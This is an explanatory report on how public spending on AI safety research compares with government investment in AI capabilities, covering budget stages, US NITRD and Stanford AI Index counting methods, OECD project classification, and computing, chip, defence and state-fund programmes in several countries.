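# Public spending on AI safety research compared with public investment in AI capabilities

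## What is being compared, and why

Many people have tried to compare what governments spend on AI safety research with what they invest in AI capabilities. In that comparison, AI safety research is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves), interpretability (working out how it arrives at its outputs), robustness (keeping it reliable under unusual or hostile conditions) and the prevention of misuse. Capability investment is spending meant to make AI systems more capable, more available or more widely used, through research, computing or industrial support. Public AI investment includes all government money for AI in a stated period, whatever its purpose.

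People compare the two kinds of spending because they think firms left to themselves spend too little on safety, and because they worry that governments speed up a technology faster than they learn to control it. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that research benefits many people besides the firm that pays for it, so even firms that invest heavily in AI invest less than would be best for society. It lists interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy among the subjects that offer any one company little short-term return. According to the same commentary, federal agencies paid for much of the early work on neural networks, computer vision and language processing, and they still fund such research. In May 2024 twenty-five researchers published a joint paper on extreme AI risks, and the University of Oxford's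 *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* carried their comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "utterly reckless" to increase the capabilities of these systems before anyone understands how to make them safe. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto asked companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

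### How public money reaches AI work

The most familiar route for public funding is the research grant, which an agency such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awards to a university team. Governments also run their own laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement laboratory, had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff working on AI in fiscal 2025. Since 2023, several governments have added AI safety institutes, which test advanced systems and do or fund safety research. The American institute is part of NIST and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its remit is wider than safety. According to a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026), its focus areas include secure deployment, the adoption of AI across the US economy and the tracking of competition with China.

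Governments also spend money on AI in ways that no research budget would show. A government can buy computing hardware and let companies and universities use it. It can buy AI systems for its own departments, which helps pay for their development and widens their use, though the contract may sit in an equipment budget not labelled as AI. It can also subsidise industry. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law that supports semiconductor manufacturing, the Department of Commerce awarded the chipmaker Intel up to $7.865bn, according to NIST's *Intel Corporation (Oregon)*. Some of the chips from subsidised factories will run AI and many will not, so anyone making the comparison has to decide how much of such an award could count as AI spending.

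### Safety, capability and neither

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a grant programme that has now closed, is a clear example of safety research funding. It supported the design of learning systems with high assurance of safety. It usefully distinguished this research from work that only improves accuracy, efficiency and scale, because a safe system must also withstand extreme events and be monitored for unsafe behaviour.

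The Indian government's purchase of computing is a very clear example of capability investment. Its IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to build up the country's AI industry, has deployed 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Safety researchers may well use some of them, but the programme's purpose is to make AI more available.

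Some spending fits neither category. In the US budget request for fiscal 2025, the president asked for $32m to help three federal offices support AI talent across the government, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Unveils Key AI Priorities in FY 2025 Budget Request*. Recruiting specialists for the civil service is neither research into AI's harms nor development of better systems. But if the recruits mainly install AI tools in government offices, the money widens the use of AI and belongs with capability spending.

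Many budget lines mix purposes. The same year's request for the Department of Energy included $455m both to advance AI for science and to increase AI's "safety, security, and resilience", as quoted by the National Law Review. That figure alone doesn't show how much would go to each purpose. People also disagree about what counts as safety research, so a safety figure means little unless it comes with a definition of what it includes.

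### One sum, from request to payment

A figure for public spending can refer to any of four stages. The first is the request, a non-binding proposal by a president or minister. A legislature then makes money legally available, usually through an appropriation. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calls the money available to an agency "budget authority". When the agency signs a contract or awards a grant, it incurs an obligation, a legally binding commitment to pay. The payment, which US budget documents call an outlay, may come years later.

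NIST's AI work is small enough to follow through most of these stages. US fiscal year 2025 ran from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (March 2024), NIST asked for an extra $47.7m and 44 new posts for AI research, testing and standards, as part of a $975.0m request for its main research account. Congress never passed that budget. In March 2025 it extended the previous year's funding arrangements to the end of September (Public Knowledge coalition letter, 2025), and the account received $857.2m.

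What became of the AI money appears two years later, in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. For fiscal 2025 the AI line had an appropriation of $51.0m and obligations of $38.2m, about three quarters as much. Anyone who set the $47.7m beside the $51.0m might conclude that Congress had given NIST more than it asked for, when the account as a whole got $117.8m less than the request. (Boundaries cause trouble too. Budget slides from NIST put the base money it planned to invest in AI that year at $10.0m, which presumably covers a narrower set of activities.)

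Agencies can carry some unobligated money past September. Congress makes some funds available for one year, after which the unused part expires, and others for several years or with no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Budget Authority* (2022). NIST's research account carried $81.0m into fiscal 2026. For that year, Congress directed NIST to put "no less than" $55m into AI research and measurement, in a statement that Federal Budget IQ quotes, and NIST records $56.0m as enacted. NIST planned AI obligations of $70.0m, presumably because of the carried-over money. For fiscal 2027, the request is $73.0m. NIST's AI spending could therefore be reported as $38.2m, $51.0m, $56.0m, $70.0m or $73.0m, all from a single document.

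The stages also overlap in time. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that by June 2026 NIST had a budget for fiscal 2026, was waiting for Congress to settle fiscal 2027 and was preparing its request for fiscal 2028. For fiscal 2027 the president had asked for $729.2m for the research account, and the House of Representatives had marked up a bill with $1,000.0m. However, $274.6m of the House sum would go to projects chosen by members of Congress, and NIST's own laboratories would get $725.4m, slightly less than the president requested. A new body can also be funded with existing money. In fiscal 2024 NIST planned to move up to $10m from its existing funds to the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024).

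The last stage, payment, is easier to see at NSF because it spends mainly through multi-year grants. The White House (2026) budget shows $7,234m of budget authority for NSF's main research account in fiscal 2025, of which the Treasury paid out $955m, about 13%, within the year. The Congressional Research Service explains that an appropriation lets an agency make commitments, which the Treasury pays as they fall due, rather than setting cash aside. In a mature account, this lag has little effect on total annual payments because commitments from earlier years are also being paid. Office of Management and Budget figures show that in the previous year NSF paid $954m from new authority and $6,431m from earlier years' balances, which together come close to that year's $7,266m of authority.

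A new programme has no backlog of old grants to pay. If a safety programme with a first appropriation of $20m paid out at NSF's rate, it would pay about $2.6m in its first year. It would then look far smaller beside an established capability programme if payments were compared than if appropriations were. Both figures in a ratio therefore have to come from the same stage of spending.

### Why a five-year headline cannot stand beside a one-year budget

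Governments often announce AI programmes as a single sum over several years. In March 2024 the Indian government announced the IndiaAI Mission with an outlay of ₹10,370 crore (a crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104bn) over five years, an average of ₹2,074 crore a year. The annual figures have been lower. For 2024–25 the government budgeted ₹552 crore and later cut the estimate to ₹173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts actual spending that year at ₹19.24 crore. For 2025–26 the budget was ₹2,000 crore and the revised estimate ₹800 crore; for 2026–27 the budget is ₹1,000 crore. The first year's actual spending, the second year's revised estimate and the third year's budget total about ₹1,819 crore, less than 18% of the announced sum.

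Suppose India also had a safety programme costing ₹20 crore a year (an invented figure). That would equal 0.2% of the full amount announced for the Mission, 1.0% of the yearly average and 2.5% of the revised estimate for 2025–26, and it would exceed what the government actually spent on the Mission in 2024–25. The 0.2% figure is a mistake because it divides one year of safety money by five years of capability money. Dividing the announced amount by five corrects the period but still counts promised money as spending. Comparing a multi-year safety pledge with a single year of capability funding makes the opposite error.

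Headline sums also change before they become commitments, and they may include other kinds of money, so different figures can be cited for the same factories. In March 2024 the Commerce Department announced $8.5bn in grants for Intel as part of a $19.5bn funding deal, as Sloan reported in *Intel wins $8.5 billion in CHIPS Act grants* (2024). The November award was the "up to" $7.865bn already mentioned, in support of nearly $90bn that Intel itself expected to invest.

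### The share and the ratio

Once the period and the stage match, two formulas are in common use, and they give different answers. Let S be safety spending, C capability spending and N spending that is neither. Total AI spending is then

T = S + C + N.

The safety share, S/T, is the fraction of all AI money that goes to safety. The safety-to-capability ratio, S/C, excludes N.

Suppose an invented budget of 100 units has 2 for safety (S), 60 for capabilities (C) and the remaining 38 for everything else (N). The safety share is 2/100, or 2%. The safety-to-capability ratio is 2/60, or about 3.3%, which is one unit of safety for every thirty of capability. The figures differ because the share divides safety spending by the whole budget, while the ratio divides it by capability spending alone. Both describe the same budget, so an advocate can cite whichever better supports their case.

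The difference matters most when somebody proposes a target. If N is zero, a one-third share leaves two thirds for capability, so S/C = (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, a ratio of 1 to 2. With N above zero the two targets come apart. Write s for the safety share and n for N/T, the part of the budget that is neither; then

S/C = s / (1 − s − n).

If N stays at 38 in the invented budget, giving safety one-third of the total would take 33.3 units and leave 28.7 for capability, so safety would get more than capability. A safety-to-capability ratio of 1 to 2 in the same budget requires only 20.7 units for safety.

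| Budget of 100 | S | C | N | Share S/T | Ratio S/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As invented | 2 | 60 | 38 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Ten units move from N to C | 2 | 70 | 28 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| One unit moves from C to S | 3 | 59 | 38 | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| One-third share, N zero | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3% | 50% |
| One-third share, N at 38 | 33.3 | 28.7 | 38 | 33.3% | 116% |
| Ratio of 1 to 2, N at 38 | 20.7 | 41.3 | 38 | 20.7% | 50% |

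Reclassifying one unit from capability to safety raises the share by half and the ratio by slightly more than half, whereas reclassifying ten units from "neither" to capability leaves the share unchanged and lowers the ratio only a little. While S is this small, an official's generous reading of a few grant abstracts can change the result more than a large revision of the total would.

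## How government AI research spending is counted

To calculate the share of government AI research spending that goes to safety, analysts first estimate the total in one of three ways. They ask government agencies what they spend on AI, add up the grants and contracts that agencies award, or search the descriptions of funded projects for signs that they involve AI. For the United States in 2024, the first method gives $3.9bn and the second gives about $5.9bn.

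### Asking the agencies

US federal agencies coordinate their computing research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which grew out of a 1991 law. Every year they report their research budgets under a common set of subject headings. There are currently twelve, including cybersecurity, robotics and large-scale data management. According to NITRD, AI got its own heading only after a 2019 presidential order called for a standard way to account for AI spending. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 then required consistent reporting. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, publishes the figures as a supplement to the president's budget.

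Each agency puts every research programme under the heading that fits its main subject, and the programmes under AI count as core AI. The agency also estimates how much of each programme under the other eleven headings is AI work, and this amount is the AI crosscut. For example, a hypothetical $10m robotics programme that includes $4m of machine learning would appear in full under robotics, and the $4m would appear again in a separate crosscut table. The AI total is core AI plus the crosscut.

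The distinction between the two classes is quite fine. In its examples, NITRD counts a chip optimised for neural networks as core AI, but puts general research on brain-like computing under a computing heading. It also counts research on how an attacker could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as core AI. Broader cybersecurity research goes under cybersecurity, and only its AI portion is included in the crosscut.

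The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), came out in May 2026, a year after the president sent Congress the budget it accompanies. The fiscal 2026 request for AI research and development was $2.8bn, made up of $1,834.0m of core AI and $988.8m of crosscut. The same tables give final budget authority for fiscal 2024 and an estimate for fiscal 2025 based on enacted appropriations. The agency figures below combine core AI and crosscut. DARPA funds high-risk military research, ARPA-H funds high-risk health research, and the Department of War is the current name of the Defense Department.

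| Agency ($m) | FY2024 core | FY2024 crosscut | FY2024 total | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 290.3 | 979.8 | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| NSF | 550.0 | 274.9 | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Department of War, without DARPA | 359.4 | 123.9 | 483.3 | 530.6 | 394.3 |
| Department of Energy | 351.6 | 115.9 | 467.5 | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | – | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
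| ARPA-H | 27.2 | 108.4 | 135.6 | 158.2 | 50.1 |
| Department of Agriculture | 102.0 | 6.8 | 108.8 | 111.1 | 99.3 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 86.3 | – | 86.3 | 38.3 | 36.4 |
| NIST | 41.6 | 10.6 | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 47.0 | – | 47.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 15.6 | 18.0 | 33.6 | 41.6 | 43.6 |
| All others | 43.7 | 36.0 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 56.4 |
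| Total | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

Most of the one-third fall in AI research funding between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, shown in the bottom row, may come from comparing an estimate for 2025 with a request for 2026. The president's request for fiscal 2025 was $3,316.1m, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), and the estimate for that year later rose to $4,191.3m. The request for fiscal 2026 was 15% lower than the request for fiscal 2025. The 2026 edition of the supplement notes that actual investments in high-priority fields tend to exceed requests, because agencies receive and fund more proposals. Dividing actual safety spending by requested AI spending will therefore tend to overstate safety's share.

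The Council's figures for past years also change. In November 2024, after fiscal 2024 had ended, the Council put that year's AI research at $2,977.5m plus $35.7m of supplemental money. Eighteen months later it put the same year at $3,911.3m, about 30% more. NIH, NSF and the Department of Energy each accounted for more than $200m of the increase.

NIH probably estimates its AI spending by multiplying the total under each research heading by a fixed percentage, not by adding up AI projects. In the 2024 edition, AI makes up 30.5% of its data-management research in each of the three years covered. In the 2026 edition, it makes up 40.3% in all three years. The AI shares of NIH's other large headings are just as steady, whereas the shares in a real portfolio of grants would vary from year to year. NIH probably raised the data-management percentage at some point, because its AI figure for fiscal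 2024 went from $399.7m to $535.2m while the heading as a whole barely changed. That single estimate is almost 14% of the national total.

Self-reporting also leads to clerical mistakes. The 2024 edition attributes part of a change in the Defense Department's communications figures to an oversight during data collection. It also lists the Food and Drug Administration's supplemental AI money as $47.5m in fiscal 2023 and $4.9m in fiscal 2024, while the 2026 edition lists the same amounts under fiscal 2024 and 2025. One edition presumably has the wrong years.

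#### Defence and intelligence work

NITRD's description of its figures as "nondefense" AI research is misleading, because the tables include the Department of War and DARPA, which together account for $805.6m in fiscal 2024, about a fifth of the total.

NITRD's budget tables have no row for the National Security Agency, the military's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office or the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, though all three participate in NITRD. A footnote lists the organisations inside the Department of War total and doesn't name the National Security Agency or the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, though some of the latter's money could be in the figure for the Secretary of War's office. The tables cover only research and development, so they also leave out spending on AI systems that the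 armed forces buy for use, which belongs with computing and industrial programmes. The three agencies without rows may fund safety work as well as capability work, so their absence could make the safety share look either too high or too low.

#### The focus area without a budget

The 2026 edition lists "Security and resilience of AI systems" as one of six focus areas for federal AI research. Its description covers much of what AI safety researchers do, including making AI systems more interpretable, controllable and steerable, countering AI-driven cyber threats, and protecting models from manipulation. The budget tables give figures by agency and by the twelve headings, one of which is AI, but not for the focus areas within AI.

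The nearest published number is the AI crosscut under cybersecurity and privacy, which was $151.1m in fiscal 2024, an estimated $199.9m in fiscal 2025 and $65.6m in the fiscal 2026 request. It is a poor substitute because it probably includes much research that uses AI to defend ordinary computer networks, and because NITRD's rules place research on security problems unique to AI under core AI instead.

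The National Science and Technology Council gave figures for some safety-related work in 2024, when it explained the larger changes between years. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, requested an extra $30.0m to start building computing facilities for testing commercial and open-source AI models for dangers to security and critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security requested an extra $16m for a combination of AI security, software assurance and data protection. These figures are only requested increases, so they can't be used to calculate what either agency spends on safety.

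NITRD can report a single programme separately when required to. The 2020 Act requires figures for the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university centres, so the 2024 edition has a table for them, which lists $69.0m for fiscal 2024. A similar table for security and resilience would give the United States an official, though debatable, figure for S.

### Adding up grants and contracts

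Award records list individual payments to universities and companies, so spending can be counted without relying on the agencies' estimates. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses these records to measure public investment in AI in the United States and Europe.

For the United States, the AI Index team took data on grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements" (flexible deals outside the normal procurement rules) from the Federal Procurement Data System. These records list each obligation separately, with its date. The team counted only the obligations made after AI-related activity first appeared in an award, and adjusted for early de-obligations, in which an agency withdrew money it had committed.

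The Stanford dating rule counts a contract only from the year its AI work begins. If an agency signed a ten-year software contract in 2015 and the contractor began AI work under it in 2021, the count would start in 2021, which avoids recording AI spending in years when there was none. But every payment after that seems to count in full, even if most of it goes to ordinary software. The section on public investment also has no definition of an AI-related award. It is therefore unclear whether a biology grant that mentions machine learning once would qualify, and the choice of criterion could change the total by a large amount.

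By this method, the United States committed about $20.4bn between 2013 and 2024: $15.9bn in grants, $3.9bn in contracts and $0.65bn in other transactions. About $5.9bn of that was committed in 2024, with $5.05bn in grants, $0.69bn in contracts and $0.12bn in other transactions. The typical award is small, with a median of $304,000 across the 22,364 grants in the data and about $150,000 across the 3,347 contracts.

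Stanford HAI compares this twelve-year total with the $285.9bn that private investors put into American AI in 2025. The public total is about 7% of the private sum, and public spending in 2024 alone is about 2% of it.

#### Why the European total is a different quantity

The AI Index team found about $3.7bn for Europe over the same twelve years, including $1.6bn for the United Kingdom, $505m for Germany and $320m for France. The data can't support the conclusion that the United States outspends Europe more than five to one, even though the US total is $20.4bn.

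The European figure excludes grants because grant records are not systematically available across European countries. The team used only procurement notices, mainly from Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's register of public contracts, and from several British registers. Grants make up 78% of the American total. Counting only contracts on both sides nearly closes the gap, with totals of $3.9bn and $3.7bn.

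European and American contract figures measure different things. The American figures are obligations, meaning money the government has legally committed to spend. European governments often buy through framework agreements, which fix terms and a maximum budget for purchases over several years, or through open lists of approved suppliers, and the public notice usually states the maximum. If a ministry sets up a hypothetical €50m framework and buys €5m of software through it, the record still shows €50m. Information on how long an award runs is often incomplete, so the team couldn't spread the maximums over the years or replace them with actual spending.

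Leaving out grants makes European public investment look too small, and using ceilings can make it look too large. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Stanford HAI presents the two sets of results separately. The missing grants matter more for a study of research spending, because most research money is awarded as grants, while procurement notices mostly record government purchases.

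### Reading project descriptions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried to overcome these national differences by applying one test to many countries' research databases. In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (2021), Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues searched 13 funding databases from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. They counted a project as AI-related if it helped to create AI tools or used existing ones to make a novel contribution to another field, such as medicine. This definition is broad enough to include a cancer study that uses machine learning to read scans in a new way.

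Most of the work behind the OECD article *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* went into choosing search terms. The team began with a base list of AI terms from NIH's medical subject headings and an earlier research paper. They then searched AI journals for words used in similar ways to those terms, using word2vec, a model that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. They added the good candidates and dropped those with too many meanings. They then repeated the search on the funding databases, which picked up terms that appear in grant descriptions.

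Finally, the team sorted the list into unambiguous terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which a neuroscientist may use in the biological sense. A project counted as AI-related if its abstract contained at least one unambiguous term or at least two ambiguous ones. The team then added up the funding for these projects. Where a database was confidential, the OECD could send its code to the funding agency, which ran it and returned only the results.

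The total rose from $207m in 2001 to almost $3.6bn in 2019. Some of that seventeenfold growth comes from databases joining the count partway through. Among funders with data for every year from 2008 to 2018, the total rose roughly fourfold, from $525m to $2.2bn. Combined funding from NIH and NSF grew from $100m in 2001 to $1.6bn in 2019, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), a note from a Washington think tank on technology policy. The two agencies also supplied over three-quarters of all the funding found across the years. But the EU's research programmes doubled their AI funding in 2019 and became the largest single source, so a count of European contracts alone can miss a lot of funding.

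The team knew each agency's full research budget, so they could also calculate AI's share. NSF, the British research councils, Innovate UK (the British government's innovation agency) and the Dutch Research Council each gave 10% to 15% of their research money to AI projects in 2019.

The team also analysed the projects' subjects, using a statistical technique that groups documents by the words that occur together in them. They found 21 topics and arranged them under five themes: general AI techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and a mixed theme of prerequisites and impact that included education and social effects. Safety was not one of the five. A project on robustness might well fall under general techniques, and one on social harms under impact, so readers can't get a safety figure from the published breakdown.

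#### Where text classification fails

Searching for terms identifies projects that mention AI but doesn't measure how much of their money pays for it, and the total includes each matching project's whole budget. The total excludes spending that has no project record, such as the purchase of a supercomputer, and none of the 13 databases belongs to a defence ministry. A fixed list of terms also becomes outdated unless somebody keeps updating it, which is the same objection the OECD article makes to surveys with fixed definitions. Classification errors are a separate problem, and they matter most for small classes such as safety research.

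Researchers also describe their projects in different languages, mostly Japanese in Japan's main grant database and English for the big American and British funders. A list of English terms would need an accurate equivalent in every other language, and "neural network" may be ambiguous in one language and clear in another. Kimura-Ida (2026), in *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT*, calls language differences a major obstacle to comparing countries and studies a model that represents sentences from several languages in a common form.

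Newer studies use a language model instead of a list of terms to classify each project from its description, and people check the results. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* applied this method to 58,746 NIH projects from 2025 and classed 15.9% of the portfolio as AI. These projects received 13.4% more funding than the rest. If the first figure is a share of projects and the second compares average funding per project, AI projects received nearly 18% of the money. Unlike a term list, a language model can identify an AI project whose description uses none of the expected words, but the totals still depend on whether a biomedical project that merely uses AI should count in full.

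The OECD's project database has also been used to sort research by purpose. The OECD's *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* trained a classifier on researchers' judgements of whether their own work was relevant to the UN's development goals. Safety research is also defined by its purpose, so this approach may suit it better than searching for AI terms.

Researchers can estimate AI's share of broader spending for countries without good project records. OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this for the EU's member states. It takes figures for items such as software, databases, telecommunications equipment and training from national accounts and other published statistics, and multiplies them by "AI intensity coefficients", percentages derived from patents, university programmes and workforce data. Unlike project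 databases, the resulting estimates cover public and private investment in every member state. However, nobody can trace them to particular grants, so they can't be used to find out how much went to safety.

### Why the American totals disagree

NITRD's tables and the AI Index can be compared agency by agency for 2024. The figures in the AI Index column below are approximate because they come from multiplying the report's 2024 totals by its percentages for each funding agency. The figures for Energy, Commerce and Agriculture cover only grants, and any contracts from those agencies are included in "all others".

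| US, 2024 ($bn) | NITRD: budget authority | AI Index: obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services, including NIH | 1.50 | 2.13 |
| National Science Foundation | 0.82 | 1.90 |
| Defence, including DARPA | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Commerce, including NIST | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Agriculture | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| All others | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Total | 3.91 | 5.86 |

The AI Index total is about $1.95bn higher than the agencies' own, and almost nine-tenths of the difference comes from NSF and the health department. Both fund research mainly through grants, and the most likely cause is that the AI Index counts whole grants while the agencies count only the AI part. The difference is clearest at NSF, whose $1.90bn in the AI Index is nearly as much as the $2.01bn it reported to NITRD for all computing research, including wireless networks and software quality. NSF's own reporting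 indicates that most of its computing research is not AI, so the AI Index has probably included many grants that NSF considers only partly AI or doesn't consider computing research at all.

Purchases add a smaller amount. The Treasury accounted for about 7% of AI contract and other-transaction spending in 2024, or roughly $58m, but reported $1.4m of AI research to NITRD. The rest was presumably spent on systems and services for the department's own use, which is capability investment but not research.

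For defence and energy, by contrast, the totals reported to NITRD are higher than those from award records. Both departments have large laboratories, and when government staff do AI research, or a laboratory does it under a general operating contract, there may be no award that mentions AI. Award records tend to miss this work, but the departments can include it in their reports to NITRD.

Timing, including the lag between appropriation and obligation, probably explains little of the gap. If the AI Index uses calendar years, its 2024 period overlaps with NITRD's fiscal 2024 by nine months. NITRD's estimate for fiscal 2025 is $4.19bn, still far below $5.86bn, so moving the period by a few months wouldn't close the gap.

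For 2019, the OECD's search found $1.6bn of AI projects at NIH and NSF, while the AI Index's cumulative totals imply about $0.43bn of AI grants from the whole federal government. The AI Index is therefore far below the OECD's count for 2019, even though it is far above the agencies' own count for 2024. Leaving out obligations made before AI appears in an award would lower the AI Index's figures for earlier years, as would searching short award records that omit what a full abstract contains. Neither obviously explains a fourfold gap. The AI Index shows annual AI grants growing almost twelvefold between 2019 and 2024, and some of that growth may come from better labelling of awards.

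The choice of total changes the safety share. If the US government spent $100m on AI safety research in fiscal 2024 (an invented figure), that would be 3.3% of AI research spending on the Council's first count for the year, 2.6% on its later one and 1.7% on the AI Index's count. The best total to use depends on how the $100m was counted. If someone added up whole grants that mention safety, the AI Index's total is the closer match, because it also seems to count whole awards. If agencies estimated the safety part of each programme, NITRD's total fits better. Dividing whole safety grants by NITRD's total would count the full cost of mixed projects as safety spending but include only part of the cost of similar projects in the total.

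## Computing, chips, defence and industrial programmes

Research budgets leave out most public spending on computing centres, chip factories, military equipment and stakes in AI companies. Governments pay for safety work mainly through research grants and the salaries of testing staff, so most of the omitted spending is for AI capabilities or for neither capabilities nor safety. Comparisons based on research budgets therefore tend to overstate safety's share of public spending on AI.

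For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress for $1.2bn for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026). This one request equals more than two-fifths of the $2.8bn requested for all federal AI research the year before.

### Public computing

Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, has been particularly vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Liu's (2026) *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The money meant to close that gap is hard to trace. The fiscal 2027 request moved $1.2bn from the department's Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum technology, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget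 Request*. This may be partly or wholly the same $1.2bn as the supercomputer money, so adding the two could count money twice. The House bill gave the new office nothing, but it gave the Office of Science $8.53bn, which was $1.39bn more than the president requested. The House Appropriations Committee listed AI and high-performance computing among the activities that would get more, so it would be wrong to conclude from the new office's funding alone that the House had refused to pay for AI. Late in 2026, when Congress still had not enacted the funding, the Senate committee published its own draft, with $54.2bn for the whole department, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

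UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's largest public research funder, has committed £1.6bn to AI for 2026 to 2030, an average of £400m a year. The figure comes from *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, a February 2026 release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It includes work that UKRI will do for the department, under plans that may change, and excludes AI spending elsewhere in UKRI's budget. The £1.6bn should not all be counted as capability spending, because one of the six priorities is "responsible and trustworthy AI", for which the release gives no sum.

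The same release mentions £36m to upgrade DAWN, a supercomputer at Cambridge, and up to £137m for AI in science, starting with drug discovery. The government had announced both before, and UKRI will deliver them under the new strategy, so adding them to the £1.6bn would probably count them twice. The government announced its larger computing plans separately. In June 2025 it promised up to £750m for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. It also plans to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of machines that includes DAWN, twentyfold by 2030.

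The European Union's headline figure is much larger, but most of it is private money. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200bn for AI. In announcements like this one, "mobilise" covers private money that officials hope to attract as well as money they control. Companies and investors were to supply about €150bn and public sources about €50bn. The total includes a €20bn fund for AI gigafactories, which are computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, built in partnership with industry. A comparison with public safety spending should count at most the €50bn, and only the part of it budgeted for a given year.

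### Chip subsidies

Intel's CHIPS Act award shows that a subsidy can change form after it is announced. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the US government shares in exchange for $8.9bn. Of that, $5.7bn was CHIPS grant money already awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2bn came from a separate programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel was due to receive about as much public money as before, but the expected cost to taxpayers fell because the government can sell shares, perhaps at a profit, whereas it doesn't expect to get a grant back.

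In November 2024 Japan's government set out a plan for more than ¥10tn of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. About ¥6tn was for subsidies and research contracts, and at least ¥4tn for investments and loan guarantees. The government hoped this would lead to more than ¥50tn of public and private investment over ten years. So roughly ¥6tn of the ¥50tn headline figure resembles grant funding, and some of that will go to chips that have little to do with AI.

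With a guarantee, the government pays only if the borrower fails. Its expected cost is roughly

expected cost = G × p × (1 − r),

where G is the amount guaranteed, p is the probability of default and r is the fraction the government would recover. For an invented guarantee of ¥100bn with a 10% chance of default and half the money recoverable, the cost is ¥5bn. The borrower still gets ¥100bn to build with. Both numbers are useful, since ¥5bn estimates what taxpayers give up and ¥100bn measures how much investment the state has made possible. Safety money is mostly grants and salaries, so the ¥5bn is the fairer figure to set beside it.

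### Defence AI

Military AI spending is difficult to separate from other spending because armed forces often buy AI as part of a weapon, vehicle or software system, so the total defence budget gives little indication of how much goes to AI. The US defence request for fiscal 2027 was $1.5tn, and Buntz notes that $350bn of this depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. The senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee later said that Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and that the total would probably end up closer to $1tn, Defense Daily reported.

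The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 is more informative because it listed autonomy separately, at $13.4bn. That is more than sixteen times the $805.6m of defence AI research in the NITRD tables for fiscal 2024. But about $9.4bn of it was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft. These aircraft need airframes, engines and radios whether or not their software can choose a route, and people pilot some of them from the ground. Counting their full price as AI spending would include a lot of ordinary aircraft manufacturing, while counting only research would leave out purchases of autonomous systems. The best figure would be the cost of the autonomy, but a contract for a finished aircraft may not state it.

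### State-backed investment funds

Some governments buy shares in AI companies through investment funds, often alongside private investors. South Korea's National Growth Fund aims to raise ₩150tn over five years, half from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private sources. It has set aside about ₩30tn for AI. If the AI portion has the same mix as the whole fund, the public half is ₩15tn, or ₩3tn a year. The ordinary budget is separate and larger, with the president requesting ₩10.1tn of AI spending for 2026.

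China relies more heavily on such funds. Its government guidance funds use money from central, provincial or city governments to attract private capital, then invest the combined sum in industries the state favours. The most cited estimate is that government venture funds put $184bn into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman reached this total by assembling data on investments by China's government and private venture funds, then adding up the government funds' investments in AI firms.

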